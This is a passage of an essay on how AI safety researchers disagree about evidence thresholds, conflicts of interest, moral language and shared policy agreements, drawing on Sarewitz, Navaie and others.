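AI safety researchers already disagree about how much evidence to require. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger the worse and less reversible a failure would be, and that researchers should examine each such claim as though it were false. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns of the opposite error, that overly cautious tests may end up "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason. Given the same test result, a researcher who follows Navaie may say that nobody has shown the model to be safe, while a colleague may say that nobody has shown it to be dangerous.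 Both are right, and repeating the test may not help them, because they disagree about which mistake to risk.

Sarewitz suggests, half playfully, that anyone who makes a scientific claim in public during a heated controversy should also state their values and private interests. A modest version would be easy to try: a researcher who estimates a risk at 3% could add that she would accept 2%. Readers with other values could use her estimate without adopting her conclusion.

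### Interested parties

Knowing someone's interests is useful, but people often wrongly infer dishonesty from them. Sarewitz cites studies finding that industry-supported drug trials tend to reach more favourable conclusions about new treatments. He doesn't attribute this to fraud, because working closely with a company can influence a scientist's judgment without the scientist noticing. The laboratories at Yucca Mountain likewise had little incentive to question a low estimate that suited the department paying for their work.

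How much to discount such a source depends on what it reports. Suppose an independent laboratory would pass 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A pass from the laboratory then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 4.5. A company testing its own models might pass 98% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones. A pass from the company multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, so it is only weak evidence of safety. But if the company reports that its own model failed, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by 20, compared with 8 for a failure reported by the laboratory. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Z.ai's admission that its model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected deserved more trust than its assurances about safeguards.

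An argument that anyone can check doesn't depend on trust in the same way. If a company points out a mistake in a critic's arithmetic, it is still a mistake, whatever the company's motives. The critic may reasonably object that the company looks only for mistakes that hurt it, but she still has to correct this one.

Accusations about interests can also distract from the real reasons people disagree. In 2001 two biologists, David Quist and Ignacio Chapela, reported in *Nature* that genes from engineered maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. The study's critics and defenders accused each other of working for a lobby, either the biotechnology industry or its opponents. Sarewitz noticed that the harshest critics mostly engineered individual plants, while the defenders worked on ecosystems. One plant geneticist dismissed the whole paper because of its methods. An ecologist agreed that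 half of it was poor but thought the other half was well supported and important. Taking away everyone's funding would not have removed this difference, and Sarewitz describes a scientist's discipline as a kind of conflict of interest that nobody can escape. People who build AI models may differ in much the same way from those who study the people harmed by them.

The best response to a suspected bias is to have someone else repeat the work. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim, or an outside attack on it. He coded this small pilot sample alone, so it gives only a rough idea. But if independent checks are that rare, readers can judge the claims by little except the researchers' reputations and motives.

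### What moral language does well

Moral language is sometimes the most accurate way to describe what happened. If a company knows that its model failed a safety test but announces that it passed, a critic who says only that the announcement was incorrect leaves out the most important fact, which is that the company knew. Saying that the company lied is a moral charge, and internal emails could show that it is true.

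Moral framing can also get people to act before the evidence is complete. Sarewitz points out that civil rights laws in the United States rested on convictions about what the future should look like, and that Congress passed the country's main environmental laws when scientists knew much less about the environment than they did by 2004. The research on peer pressure suggests that moral conviction also helps dissenters hold out when their colleagues or employers disagree.

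Requiring everyone to stick to the evidence can favour whoever benefits from excluding other concerns. Under World Trade Organization rules, as Sarewitz describes them, a country can restrict genetically modified food only on the basis of a scientific risk assessment. But in many European countries, most people surveyed said they wouldn't buy such food even if it were safe, cheaper and environmentally friendly. Among other things, they distrusted the companies selling it and worried about what would happen to European farming. These concerns had no place in a debate about risk, so the rule gave priority to free trade while appearing neutral. Issues in Science and Technology's *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* makes the related criticism that scientific debates often admit only people with credentials. An illustrator shouldn't need a forecast to object that a company trained its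 model on her work without asking.

But powerful people use moral language too. Andreessen, a prominent investor, compared slowing AI to murder. And a critic can abandon neutral language and still be accurate. Accuracy matters more when she has little power, because her opponents will use any mistake to dismiss her.

In 2026, the researchers who had measured moral opposition to AI discussed with their readers whether such opposition is reasonable. One of the researchers thought that people should moralize as little as possible and that their moral views should respond to evidence, because someone who follows a fixed rule regardless of its consequences can't discover that the rule is wrong. The researcher's example was the belief, common in many countries, that homosexuality is an abomination. Another participant wanted to keep the moral critics involved but make their criticism more accurate,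 since AI companies already have money and lobbyists and can easily dismiss a complaint that is factually wrong. A reader suggested that people turn to moral language after companies have refused to listen. Another objected that the studies hadn't compared how hard it is to get critics to talk with how hard it is to get companies to put responsibility before profit.

Oldemburgo de Mello returned to the subject that August, in an essay that judges principled opposition by what is known about AI and moralization. How far evidence can settle such a dispute depends largely on the principle. No measurement of AI's benefits would refute the principle that companies shouldn't use artists' work without permission, but whether a particular company broke it is a factual question. Someone who opposes AI art on this ground should therefore be willing to look at the contracts.

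### Agreeing on what to do

People who can't agree on values may still agree on an action. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Judges with different philosophies of law, for example, can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed this approach for AI policy, so that people worried about present harms and people worried about long-term ones could support the same measures without first deciding whose worry matters more.

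Clara and David could have made such an agreement before they saw the evidence. Suppose she had put the probability of a loss at 20% and he had put it at 1%, with an expected loss of 2B for both. They could have signed the same petition against the release, although she feared a fairly likely, moderate disaster and he feared an unlikely, enormous one. If research then persuaded them both that the probability was 3%, she would want to take her name off, so agreeing on the probability would have ended their agreement about the release. People who make such agreements should probably decide in advance what happens when the evidence changes.

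There is some evidence that people can agree on a policy for different reasons. The Montreal Protocol brought together governments and a chemical company that wanted the same ban for different reasons. In AI, the *Asterisk* article showed forecasters and sceptics backing several of the same policies, but it was a statement by a few writers. Nobody appears to have measured how long agreements like it last or whether they change what governments or companies do. The November 2026 statement against Anthropic is less promising because its signatories agreed on an accusation but not on what to do.

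A text that everyone accepts may also settle nothing. Sarewitz describes a plan to measure global warming by sending sound across the ocean, which biologists opposed because it might harm whales. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took its report as permission to go ahead, and the biologists took it as proof that they had been right to object. An agreement that AI companies should release their models "responsibly" could likewise leave the dispute unresolved, because Clara and David would both sign it and each would expect the other to give in.
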